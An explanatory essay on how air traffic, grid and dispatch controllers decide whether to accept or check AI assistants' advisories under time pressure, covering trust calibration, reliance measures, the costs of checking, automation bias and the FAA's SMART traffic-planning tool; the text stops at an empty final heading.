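# Trust between controllers and AI assistants when there is little time to check advice

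## Controllers, AI assistants and the decision to accept advice

Controllers direct live operations. An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart, a grid operator keeps power lines within their limits, an emergency dispatcher decides which ambulance goes where, and a military battle manager decides whether a radar track is a threat. For decades their computers mostly displayed information such as positions, loads and alarms. A growing number of controllers now also receive recommendations from AI assistants, which propose actions for the controller to accept, change or reject. Some assistants run on language models, some on other learned models, and some on plain mathematical optimisation. With all of them, the controller has little time to decide and can see only part of the reasoning behind the advice, so the type of system matters less to the controller than one might think.

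A controller can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. The first error gets most of the attention, but the second can also kill people, since a controller who dismisses a sound warning may fail to prevent an accident.

### One advisory from start to finish

En-route controllers handle aircraft in cruise. In an invented but ordinary case, two airliners are flying level at 35,000 feet, each covering eight nautical miles a minute. One is heading east and is 44 miles from the point where their tracks cross. The other is heading north and is 48 miles from it. In radar-covered en-route airspace, controllers must typically keep aircraft at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If no one intervenes, these two will pass 2.8 miles apart in a little under six minutes.

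The assistant reads radar positions, flight plans and winds, projects both tracks forward, finds the conflict and recommends that the northbound aircraft turn 20 degrees left to pass behind the other. Such a recommendation is called an advisory. Assuming straight tracks, no wind and an instant turn, the aircraft pass about 14 miles apart if the turn starts at once, and each minute of waiting reduces that distance by roughly two miles. A controller who wants seven miles, to leave some margin over the legal minimum of five, needs the turn to begin within about 3.6 minutes. The radio call, the pilot's readback and the pilot's reaction take a bit more than half a minute, which leaves the controller three minutes. This is the time budget, the time between the arrival of an advisory and the last moment when acting on it still works.

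During the three minutes available to decide on this advisory, the controller may also be handling a dozen other aircraft on the frequency, some of them calling. That could leave only twenty seconds of attention for the advisory.

In twenty seconds, the controller can accept the advisory, check it, or reject the turn and move one aircraft to another height. Checking means using other information to test the advisory before acting on it, such as glancing at the airspace to the left of the northbound aircraft to see whether a third aircraft is there. A full check, or validation, would mean projecting every nearby track again by hand, which would take longer than the time available. Any of these choices might be right. The assistant's advice could be wrong because of something missing from its data, such as a thunderstorm on the new heading or a climb that the controller approved by voice ten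 seconds ago.

Suppose the controller accepts the turn, the pilot makes it, and the two aircraft pass a dozen miles apart. This was probably a success, but the controller learns very little about the assistant from it. Because the turn removed the conflict, nobody can find out whether the predicted 2.8 miles was accurate or whether a shift in the wind would have separated the aircraft anyway. If the controller had rejected the turn and changed one aircraft's altitude instead, the result would have been just as uneventful, and nobody would know how the turn would have worked out.

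### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary for this decision comes from research on cockpits and industrial plants that predates current AI. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the usual starting point. It treats trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which here means what the controller does with the advisory.

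Trust and reliance can easily diverge. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. A controller with twenty seconds to spare is in that position. Conversely, a controller may think highly of the assistant and still check every advisory because the rules require it. A questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor guide to whether controllers rely on the assistant.

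An assistant's trustworthiness is how good its advice is, and under what conditions. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Over-trust is more trust than the assistant's reliability warrants, and under-trust is less. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) takes a stricter definition from earlier work, in which trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Under that definition, if a controller trusts a reliable assistant because its display looks good, the trust is not calibrated. It only happens to match the assistant's reliability, and the controller would also trust a worse assistant with an equally attractive display.

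Lee and See also separated calibration from resolution, which is how much trust changes with real differences in reliability. Suppose an assistant is right in 95% of its advisories about aircraft in level flight, which make up four fifths of the total, and in 70% of those about aircraft that are climbing or descending. Overall it is right 90% of the time. A controller who gives every advisory a 90% chance of being right has the correct average but no resolution, and will check level-flight advisories too often and the others far too rarely. When there is time to check only some advisories, resolution is arguably more useful than calibration, because it helps the controller choose which ones to check.

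In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the term misuse for relying on automation when one should not, and disuse for neglecting automation that would have helped. Disuse often follows a run of false alarms.

Misuse can come about through automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking at other information. The controller in the example shows this bias by ordering the turn without glancing to the left. A controller who stops looking for conflicts because the assistant raises none shows it too. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. It is hard to diagnose because it depends on how much checking is appropriate. A controller who checks one advisory in fifty may be complacent or sensible, depending on how much time and attention a check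 takes and how serious a missed error would be.

### Why the acceptance rate is uninformative

Each advisory is right or wrong, and the controller accepts or rejects it. That gives four cases.

| | Controller accepts | Controller rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse) | Appropriate rejection |

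Managers and vendors like to report how often controllers accept an assistant's advice, because any logging system can count it. But the acceptance rate adds up the left-hand column and throws away the difference between its two cells. If *p* is the share of advisories that are right, *h* the share of right ones that the controller accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones that the controller accepts, then

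acceptance rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and a great many pairs of *h* and *f* give the same answer. Here are three controllers who each receive 1,000 advisories, of which 900 are right.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Acceptance rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% | 0 |
| Controller B | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 180 |
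| Controller C | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 200 |

A controller's acceptance rate doesn't show whether they reject the right advisories. Suppose one advisory in ten is wrong, and three controllers each reject one in ten. Controller A rejects only the wrong ones, Controller B rejects more or less at random, and Controller C rejects only correct ones.

A fourth controller, who accepted everything without checking, would make 100 mistakes, fewer than B or C. Checking helps only if the controller can tell right advice from wrong, and a controller in a hurry may check so badly that they make more mistakes than if they had accepted everything. This doesn't show that blind acceptance is better, because all 100 of its mistakes are wrong advisories that went through, and in air traffic control one of those may do far more harm than a needless rejection.

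Researchers have been slow to apply this. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure separates good advice from bad. Even these experiments had been selected because they measured appropriate reliance in some form; the reviewers had excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Benk and Sokol similarly complain that studies often treat the number of times a person follows the AI as a measure of calibrated trust.

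Even the four-cell table omits what the controller would have done alone. If the controller had already decided on a left turn before the advisory suggested one, accepting it involved no reliance. One line of work that Raees and Papangelis describe therefore records the person's own decision first and counts only the cases where person and AI differ. It measures how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. This is a better measure, and 20 of the 22 experiments used some form of it. However, it fits live control rather poorly. A controller with a three-minute budget and a busy frequency may not form an independent plan before the advisory arrives, and saving that effort is a large part of why anyone installs an assistant. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices instead of people who do the task for a living.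 Their findings should be applied to control rooms with some care.

A more basic objection is that the whole scheme assumes somebody can say which advisories were right. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and that researchers misapply it to situations where the goals are unsettled. The crossing aircraft come close to a small-world problem because the turn either keeps them five miles apart or does not. But the merit of a recommendation to send forty flights around a storm by a longer route depends on how one weighs fuel against delay and one airline's passengers against another's.

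### Hours, minutes and seconds

How much a controller can check depends primarily on the time available, which differs by a factor of about a thousand between operations.

Traffic flow planning works on a scale of hours. Planners look for places where demand exceeds the capacity of the airspace or an airport, and they delay or reroute flights to fix the imbalance. The United States does this through a nationwide planning system, which the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* describes as covering both strategic and tactical measures. Planners usually have time to validate a recommendation, ask a colleague, or wait ten minutes and look again.

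Controllers usually have minutes to resolve an en-route conflict, and much of the work of keeping a power grid stable happens on the same time scale. When an overloaded transmission line heats up and sags, the operator has perhaps a quarter of an hour to change what the generators produce or switch the current onto other lines. That leaves time to check advice partially, but often not fully. Software that detects aircraft conflicts many minutes ahead has been standard for years, but software that proposes solutions is newer. GridOptions suggests switching actions to Dutch grid operators, and Project Bluebird, a British research programme, has tested AI agents on air traffic control in simulation.

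In collision avoidance, people have only seconds to respond. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which orders the pilots to climb or descend about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilots have about five seconds to respond. The order goes straight to the cockpit, bypassing the controller on the ground. A battle manager facing an incoming missile may have a similarly short time. Five seconds is too short to validate an order, so the engineers and regulators who decide whether to field such a system have to check it beforehand.

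Good advice is easier to define when there is less time to check it. Advice that leads to a collision is clearly bad, whereas people can debate the merits of a flow plan at length. Controllers therefore have the most time to check advice when it is hardest to say what they should check for.

### SMART, the American traffic-planning tool

The most prominent assistant in American air traffic management in late 2026, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), works on a timescale of hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put it into operation on September 21, 2026, in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by November 10 the agency had announced its extension to all 22 en-route centres, which handle cruising aircraft across the country.

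SMART plans traffic flows rather than separating aircraft, so it would not help the controller with the two crossing airliners. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on shift, to predict where congestion will build up. It makes recommendations about schedules, routes and arrival order, according to an Ars Technica report that Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reprinted at length.

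Official descriptions vary on how far ahead SMART looks. The FAA's fact sheet, *SMART One Pager*, describes a shared view of the airspace "before flights depart", with forecasts that SMART updates through the day. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the adjustments would also include timing at points along the route, which means after take-off (quoted in Airways' *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment*). AVweb's earlier *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain* described a tool for resolving problems hours in advance. Officials also envisage predictions up to six months ahead, according to FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.

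FAA specialists in Washington analyse and validate a recommendation, then forward it to the agency's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends it to the local facility. Ryan writes that local management then decides whether to carry it out, and that controllers remain responsible for separation. In the Ars Technica account, local controllers make that choice. This difference matters because a manager and a controller working live traffic have very different amounts of time to decide. Having several reviewers should help catch errors, but they could also rely on one another's checks. A local manager who receives a recommendation that Washington has already validated has an obvious reason not to check it closely.

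Officials have mostly responded to the fear that AI will take over the job. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy dismissed the idea of AI managing the airspace with "hell no". Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported in September that he had promised "a slow roll into the airspace". Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, had called new technology a "force multiplier" in the spring, according to Michigan Public (2026). These statements have little bearing on over-reliance, because a controller can keep both the job and the final say and still approve whatever the screen recommends.

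The maker, Air Space Intelligence, holds a 12-year, $875 million contract that covers SMART and the larger flow-management system around it. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, discussed the public's anxiety about AI in an interview with Rose (2026), *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. The company's best evidence is an older product, Flyways, which suggests routes to airline dispatchers and leaves the choice to them. Alaska Airlines has used it since 2021 and credits it with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Bret Peyton, who runs the airline's operations control, told NPR that its dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw results (*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026). Trust ought to grow in roughly this way, though sceptics in the same report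 doubt that a tool for one airline's dispatchers will scale to the whole American airspace.

Other critics think SMART will leave bigger problems in air traffic control unsolved, as Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. On November 13, three days after the nationwide announcement, the FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours, which could be seen as an example of those problems. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency ruled out SMART as the cause. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic system had crashed it (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

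The objection most relevant to trust came from Congress, where more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on October 9 to suspend the tool until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, staff training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before it went nationwide. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had also voiced doubts, said a talk with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The nationwide announcement came 50 days after the launch and did not address the questions about testing and training.

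The FAA said that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and all of them belong in the left-hand column of the four-cell table, which covers advice that people accepted. Judging whether the specialists and local managers rely on SMART appropriately would also require knowing how many recommendations they turned down and how many of those would have saved time.

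## How much checking is appropriate

A controller who accepted an advisory unchecked was not necessarily wrong, even if the advice turned out to be bad. Whether the decision was sound depends on how the expected benefits of checking compared with the expected drawbacks, given what the controller could know at the time.

### When a check pays

Suppose a controller will accept an advisory unless a check turns up a problem. Six quantities matter.

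| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the advice is wrong |
| *d* | chance that the check catches wrong advice |
| *L* | loss from acting on wrong advice |
| *D* | cost of the delay |
| *f* | chance that the check leads the controller to reject right advice |
| *M* | cost of rejecting right advice |

(In the formula for the acceptance rate, *p* was the share of advisories that were right and *f* the share of wrong ones that the controller accepted. Both letters change meaning here.)

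Accepting without a check has an expected loss of *p*·*L*. A controller who checks pays *D* whatever happens. Wrong advice still gets through with probability *p*·(1 − *d*), and the controller rejects right advice with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*. So checking is better when

*p*·*L* > *D* + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M*

and subtracting *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* from both sides leaves

*p*·*d*·*L* > *D* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M*

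The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes through delay and the rejection of good advice.

This kind of reasoning goes back at least to *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which weighed misses and false alarms, how serious each would be, and the prior chance of a failure to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

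Here are two checks of the same advisory, with *p* = 0.02, *L* = 1000, *D* = 5 and *M* = 40. The numbers are illustrative, and only the ratios between *L*, *D* and *M* matter.

| | Careful check | Hurried check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching wrong advice (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of rejecting right advice (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Expected gain | 16 | 6 |
| Cost of delay | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of rejecting right advice | about 2 | about 6 |
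| Total cost | about 7 | about 11 |
| Better choice | check | accept unchecked |

A hurried check takes less time, so the loss from delay should be smaller. But even with no loss from delay, the check would be almost worthless, because it would gain 6 and lose 5.88 through good advice that the controller rejects in haste. If *f* had stayed at 0.05, a quick check would be worthwhile whenever the loss from delay was less than about 4. Experiments would have to show whether time pressure makes people reject more good advice.

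With these figures, the careful check is worth doing if more than about one advisory in 115 is wrong, while the hurried check is worth doing only if more than about one in 28 is wrong.

The answer also depends on the stakes. If acting on wrong advice does ten times as much harm, the hurried check gains 60 and is worth making. But raising *M* has the opposite effect. In collision avoidance, rejecting a correct order to climb can be as deadly as obeying a wrong one. If *M* is 1000, the same as *L*, even the careful check loses 54 to gain 16. It would be worthwhile only if the pilot wrongly rejected fewer than about 1.1% of correct orders. People who say that a human should always double-check when lives are at stake tend to overlook the deaths that rejecting correct advice can cause.

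The harm from delay depends on when the check happens. For the two crossing airliners, each minute of waiting reduced their eventual separation by about two miles. A twenty-second check at the start would have reduced it by only 0.7 of a mile out of 14, but the same check at the end of the available time would have reduced the controller's safety margin. Checking also takes attention away from other aircraft, which may do more harm than the lost separation.

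The other complication is that catching an error helps only if the controller then does something better. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, therefore multiply the gain from a caught error by the chance that the worker gets the task right alone. If that chance is 75%, the figure in their main example, the careful check gains 12 instead of 16, so it is still worth doing.

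### Wrong advice accepted for good reasons

Under the cost test, a controller can accept wrong advice without having relied on the assistant too much. Many researchers use a different standard. Raees and Papangelis, for example, adopt a definition in which people rely appropriately when they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system fails this standard, even if their results improve, because they are merely complying.

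*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that judging reliance case by case leads to contradictions, with the same people appearing to rely on the AI both too little and too much. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet when researchers look at individual cases, they find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

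Guo and colleagues instead look at how often someone follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare this with what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information. Following the AI more often than that is over-reliance. They split the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Controller B, who accepted 90% of advisories but chose the rejects more or less at random, would have mostly a discrimination problem, assuming the screen held enough information to do better. Telling B to trust the assistant less would not address that problem.

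This seems the better standard for a controller, with one amendment. The rational person in the framework takes in all the available information perfectly and without spending any time, whereas a controller has to spend seconds on every item. The controller should therefore be compared with a rational person who also needs time to check. Still, average results can hide the value of being able to tell right advice from wrong, because a controller who accepts everything will do well only for as long as the assistant does.

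### How long to check and when to stop

A controller can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance that an error remains undetected falls exponentially with time. In this model, if a thirty-second check catches 80% of errors, a seven-second check catches 30%. Each extra second catches fewer errors than the one before.

Lijo then works out how long a worker should spend on a draft from an AI. If *k* is the average time needed to find an error that is there, *c* the cost of letting it through and *R* the cost of repairing it, checking pays only when the error rate exceeds

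*k* / (*c* − *R*)

With *k* at 5 minutes, *c* at 600 and *R* at 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. It is close to the 0.87% at which the careful check above broke even, but this is a coincidence, since both sets of numbers are invented. Above the threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate.

For Lijo's worker, a better AI does not reduce the number of errors that get through per hundred drafts, at least until it is good enough to leave unchecked. A worker with accurate beliefs checks for less time, so the gain is speed. This probably doesn't apply to a busy controller. Lijo's worker can keep checking for as long as it is worthwhile, but a controller who runs out of time has to stop sooner. If the assistant's error rate halves and the controller still spends the same few seconds on each advisory, half as many errors get through.

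In the model, a worker who believes that the AI errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who believes that it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that people who must be wrong about their AI should be wrong "in the paranoid direction".

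This advice is sensible for office work, but a controller should be more careful with it because the model leaves out deadlines and the possibility of rejecting a good draft. Excessive distrust does more harm when the model includes both.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs, each containing nine figures. When the reviewer was told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let an error through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works when an agent has explicit costs to minimise, but weak evidence about people.

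The controller also doesn't know the value of *p*. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a worker needs 352 checked drafts in a row without an error. A controller making sixty careful checks an hour would need about six hours for a run that long, and rather more if the checks miss one error in five. The advisories would also have to be of the same kind, because a clean record on level flight in good weather is weak evidence about descents through a storm.

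Checking more often can also make things worse when an assistant carries out a task in several steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) simulated such agents with a user who confirmed the work at some of the steps. Completion time followed a U-shape as checks became more frequent, because users who rarely checked had to redo a lot of work and those who checked constantly lost time to confirmations. When each step had a 70% chance or less of being right, it was best to check nearly every one. Grid operators face a similar trade-off with a sequence of switching actions, though they can't always return a live grid to the point where the mistake happened.

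### Ninety advisories an hour

So far, each advisory has been considered on its own. Now suppose that 90 arrive in an hour and that a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking them all would take 45 minutes. If the controller's other work leaves only 30 minutes free, the controller can check 60 of them, or two thirds.

When there isn't time to check every advisory, a check has to be worth more than the one it displaces, as well as worth the time it takes. The controller should start with the advisories where a check gains the most per second and work down. These are usually the ones that are most likely to be wrong or where an error would do the most harm, provided that a check has a decent chance of finding the error. A very risky advisory can still be a poor choice to check if nothing on the screen would reveal the error.

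The invented assistant is right in 95% of its advisories about level flight and 70% of those about climbing or descending aircraft. Of 90 advisories, 72 concern level flight and 18 climbs or descents. On average, nine are wrong, and more than half of those are about climbs or descents. With the penalties used earlier, all 90 are worth checking carefully. The controller can spend the 30 minutes in several ways.

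| Use of the 30 minutes | Wrong advisories caught, out of 9 | Right advisories rejected, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 careful checks, chosen at random | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Careful checks of all 18 climbs and descents, then 42 of the others | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 20-second checks of all 90 | 5.9 | 4.1, or 8.1 if haste doubles *f* |

A controller who chooses well which advice to check catches an extra error an hour without spending more time checking. This is the practical value of resolution, and it requires only a rough idea of where the assistant is weak.

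Checking every advisory for less time works better than one might expect, because on Lijo's curve the last ten seconds of a check add little. The danger is in the right-hand column, because the controller now rushes the check on all 81 correct advisories. If haste makes the controller worse at telling good advice from bad, needless rejections increase quickly.

Controllers therefore cannot follow a rule to fully validate every advisory here, because it requires 45 minutes of work in 30 minutes. They have to break the rule, neglect other traffic, or glance at each advisory and call it validated. Controllers would probably catch more errors under a rule that named the kinds of advisory to check first, even though it would formally require less checking.

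Hourly averages also overstate how many advisories a controller can check. Advisories come in bunches because a single storm produces several conflicts. If ten arrive together and each must be acted on within three minutes, a controller doing nothing else could check only six in time.

### When rare checking is complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticised researchers who had inferred complacency from the failures that operators missed. An operator with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something breaks, even if they divide their attention perfectly, and a very reliable system needs only an occasional look. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of checking and then show that the operator checked less often than that.

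The cost test supports the same conclusion. If an assistant is wrong once in 500 advisories, a careful check gains 1.6 and loses about 7, so the controller should normally accept. Eventually an unchecked advisory will be wrong. The policy will still have been sound, even though the controller will look careless in hindsight and investigators may well blame complacency for the accident.

This is a good argument, but finding the optimal rate is hard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts it for a flight simulation in which participants handled several tasks, one of them automated. Participants with highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's ideal, but they became more efficient over time, which would be surprising if the automation was making them complacent. In this model, the best way to divide attention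 was the same however reliable the automation was. That is hard to reconcile with the cost test, where more reliable advice deserves fewer checks, and it suggests that whether people are judged complacent can depend heavily on which model of optimal checking is used.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the checks people made with the checks the task required. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something failed, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which used a later version of the same simulation, participants could verify most diagnoses by looking at two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds. This let the computer record which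 readings each person had looked at before ordering a repair.

In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey scored each participant's checking from 0, for no verification, to 1, for looking at every reading needed to confirm the diagnosis. The 23 engineering students whose data they analysed looked at 60% of the necessary readings on average. Near the end, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of them followed it. Those who caught the error had averaged 0.89 on earlier faults, compared with 0.49 for those who missed it.

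So the score measures something real, but it compares people with a complete check, whereas Moray and Inagaki had asked for a comparison with the optimal amount of checking. The students also had two other tasks to do, and nobody worked out how much the time spent on readings took away from those tasks or how bad a wrong repair was. A student who scored 0.6 might have been complacent or checked about the right amount. The experimenters had warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it, which favours the harsher interpretation.

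One in five of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong, so even a complete check doesn't guarantee that the controller will catch the error.

People can also check too little even when they judge the assistant correctly. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers weigh the effort of checking against their own losses from a mistake, which may be smaller than the institution's. In their main example, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. The same can happen with the careful check above. If a bad advisory causes a total loss of 1000 but the controller bears only 400 of it, the controller gains 6.4 from the check and loses about 7 by doing it, so a self-interested controller skips it. Better information about the assistant's reliability would not change this, because the controller's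 beliefs were already correct. The gap between the controller's loss and the total loss is presumably small for collisions, which no controller takes lightly, but it could be large for a wasteful reroute whose cost falls entirely on an airline.

### Whether deference is wrong in itself

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) reject the assumption made so far, that accepting advice unchecked is wrong only because of the harm that may follow. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which an operator follows the system without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which the operator has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence. Strong bias troubles them more, because the operator treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than their own.

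One of their arguments concerns autonomy. They imagine a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices its irregular edges and the patient's history of smoking and judges that it probably isn't benign, but discharges the patient anyway, assuming the software knows better. They argue that this action is not fully the radiologist's own because it contradicts what the radiologist believes. They admit that the argument fails when the operator is merely unsure and has reason to trust the system more. Even then, they say, trust has to respond to experience. Someone who keeps abandoning correct judgements for a system's errors, and never trusts it less, is no longer really revising their beliefs.

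They partly blame organisations. If an operator must write a long justification for departing from the advice but none for following it, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and operators may gradually stop thinking of the decision as theirs.

Their other argument is about duty. A person is kept in charge of life-and-death decisions, they argue, so that somebody exercises judgement on behalf of those affected. An operator who has seen evidence against the advice and can only reply that the system is usually right has given a reason to trust the system, but not to take this particular action. They even hold that an error made through such deference is morally worse than the same error by a machine openly given the authority to decide.

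Much of what critics object to also fails the cost test. If the controller makes the careful check and finds a reason for doubt, the chance that the advice is wrong rises from 2% to about 25%. Accepting the advice then has an expected loss of about 246, against 30 for rejecting it, so a controller who accepts it anyway is making a mistake.

The hurried check is a harder case. When it raises a doubt, the chance that the advice is wrong rises only to about 4%, because most such doubts are false alarms. The expected loss is then about 39 for accepting the advice and 38 for rejecting it, so neither is clearly better. A controller who thinks "that looks odd, but I've had two seconds and the assistant is nearly always right" may be deferring, but it's hard to see what they have done wrong.

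The argument from duty is strongest when a decision involves weighing people against one another, such as choosing which emergency call gets the only free ambulance. It is weaker when the question is whether two aircraft will pass five miles apart, since passengers presumably care much more about that distance than about whose judgement produced it. A controller who accepts level-flight advisories unchecked to have time for the climbing aircraft can justify this by the safety of the people on board, and is still using judgement in deciding what to check.

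Jovchevski and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something people can't verify or would take unreasonably long to assess. They also count evidence as accessible only if the operator could realistically use it, so errors made under an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias. Their proposed remedies, which prompt operators to reflect or show them counter-evidence, are meant for work without severe time pressure.

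The hardest case Jovchevski and colleagues discuss is the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza. They cite reporting that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving a target. They argue that if those analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. The same reasoning applies, with far less at stake, to an organisation that sends 90 advisories an hour to a controller with time to check 60. The organisation has chosen to leave 30 unchecked, and it can't fairly blame the controller when one of them is wrong.

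## What time pressure does to checking

People under time pressure mostly look at fewer things and favour the obvious ones. When time runs out, they tend to settle for an answer already in front of them, which may well be the assistant's. A controller with 90 advisories an hour and time to check 60 could ration the checks more sensibly by starting where the assistant is weakest.

This often makes them follow advice more. Whether it makes their decisions worse is a separate question, and the experiments disagree about it.

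### From a short time budget to a default answer

People respond to a deadline by working faster (acceleration), concentrating on the information they consider most important (filtering), and ignoring some of it completely (omission), as Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues explain in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. People can speed up only so much, so the tighter the deadline, the less they can rely on speed alone.

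With the two crossing airliners, a controller in a hurry might look only for a third aircraft, probably the most likely problem, and skip the weather and the latest clearances. But a climb the controller approved by voice may also be missing from the assistant's data, so checking the clearances, which seemed less important, could be the only way to catch the error.

Under time pressure, attention narrows to whatever stands out, according to a review by Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*. Advisories are usually designed to stand out. They also give the controller a ready answer, whereas the controller has to work one out from the evidence on a weather display.

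Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. Moving away from this anchor takes effort, and people under time pressure may stop too early. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues argue in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) that an AI recommendation works as an anchor. A controller who runs out of time while still looking for problems with an advisory will probably accept it.

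Neerincx and colleagues also describe models in which people gather evidence until they are sure enough to act, and a deadline lowers the certainty they demand. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, which is odds of nine to one. A controller who wants to be 95% sure, or nineteen to one, needs a check that roughly doubles those odds. If a deadline lowers the requirement to 85%, the advisory is enough without a check, even though the controller's opinion of the assistant hasn't changed.

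### Less searching, measured directly

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tracked what people left unsearched. Its 45 novice participants looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. Each image went grey after a fifth of a second, and participants had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, so the computer could record how much each person searched. In half the trials, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time marked the bag as safe or dangerous before the search began.

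The five-second group searched faster than the ten-second group, uncovering about 15% of the image per second compared with 11%, but they still gave up sooner on bags that contained no weapon. They also relied more on where they expected weapons to be. In the quarter of the image that held 70% of the weapons, they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate than elsewhere. The ten-second group showed no such difference.

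Overall accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed weapons. Late answers counted as "no weapon", which may explain some of the drop. Control rooms have similar defaults. If nobody acts on an advisory in time, the aircraft keep flying as they were.

The aid made people search harmless bags less, but the shorter limit did not make them depend on it more. They arguably should have depended on it more, because with less time they became worse than the aid at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. On a standard measure of sensitivity, the aid scored 2.59, while participants scored 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five.

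### Short deadlines and wrong advice

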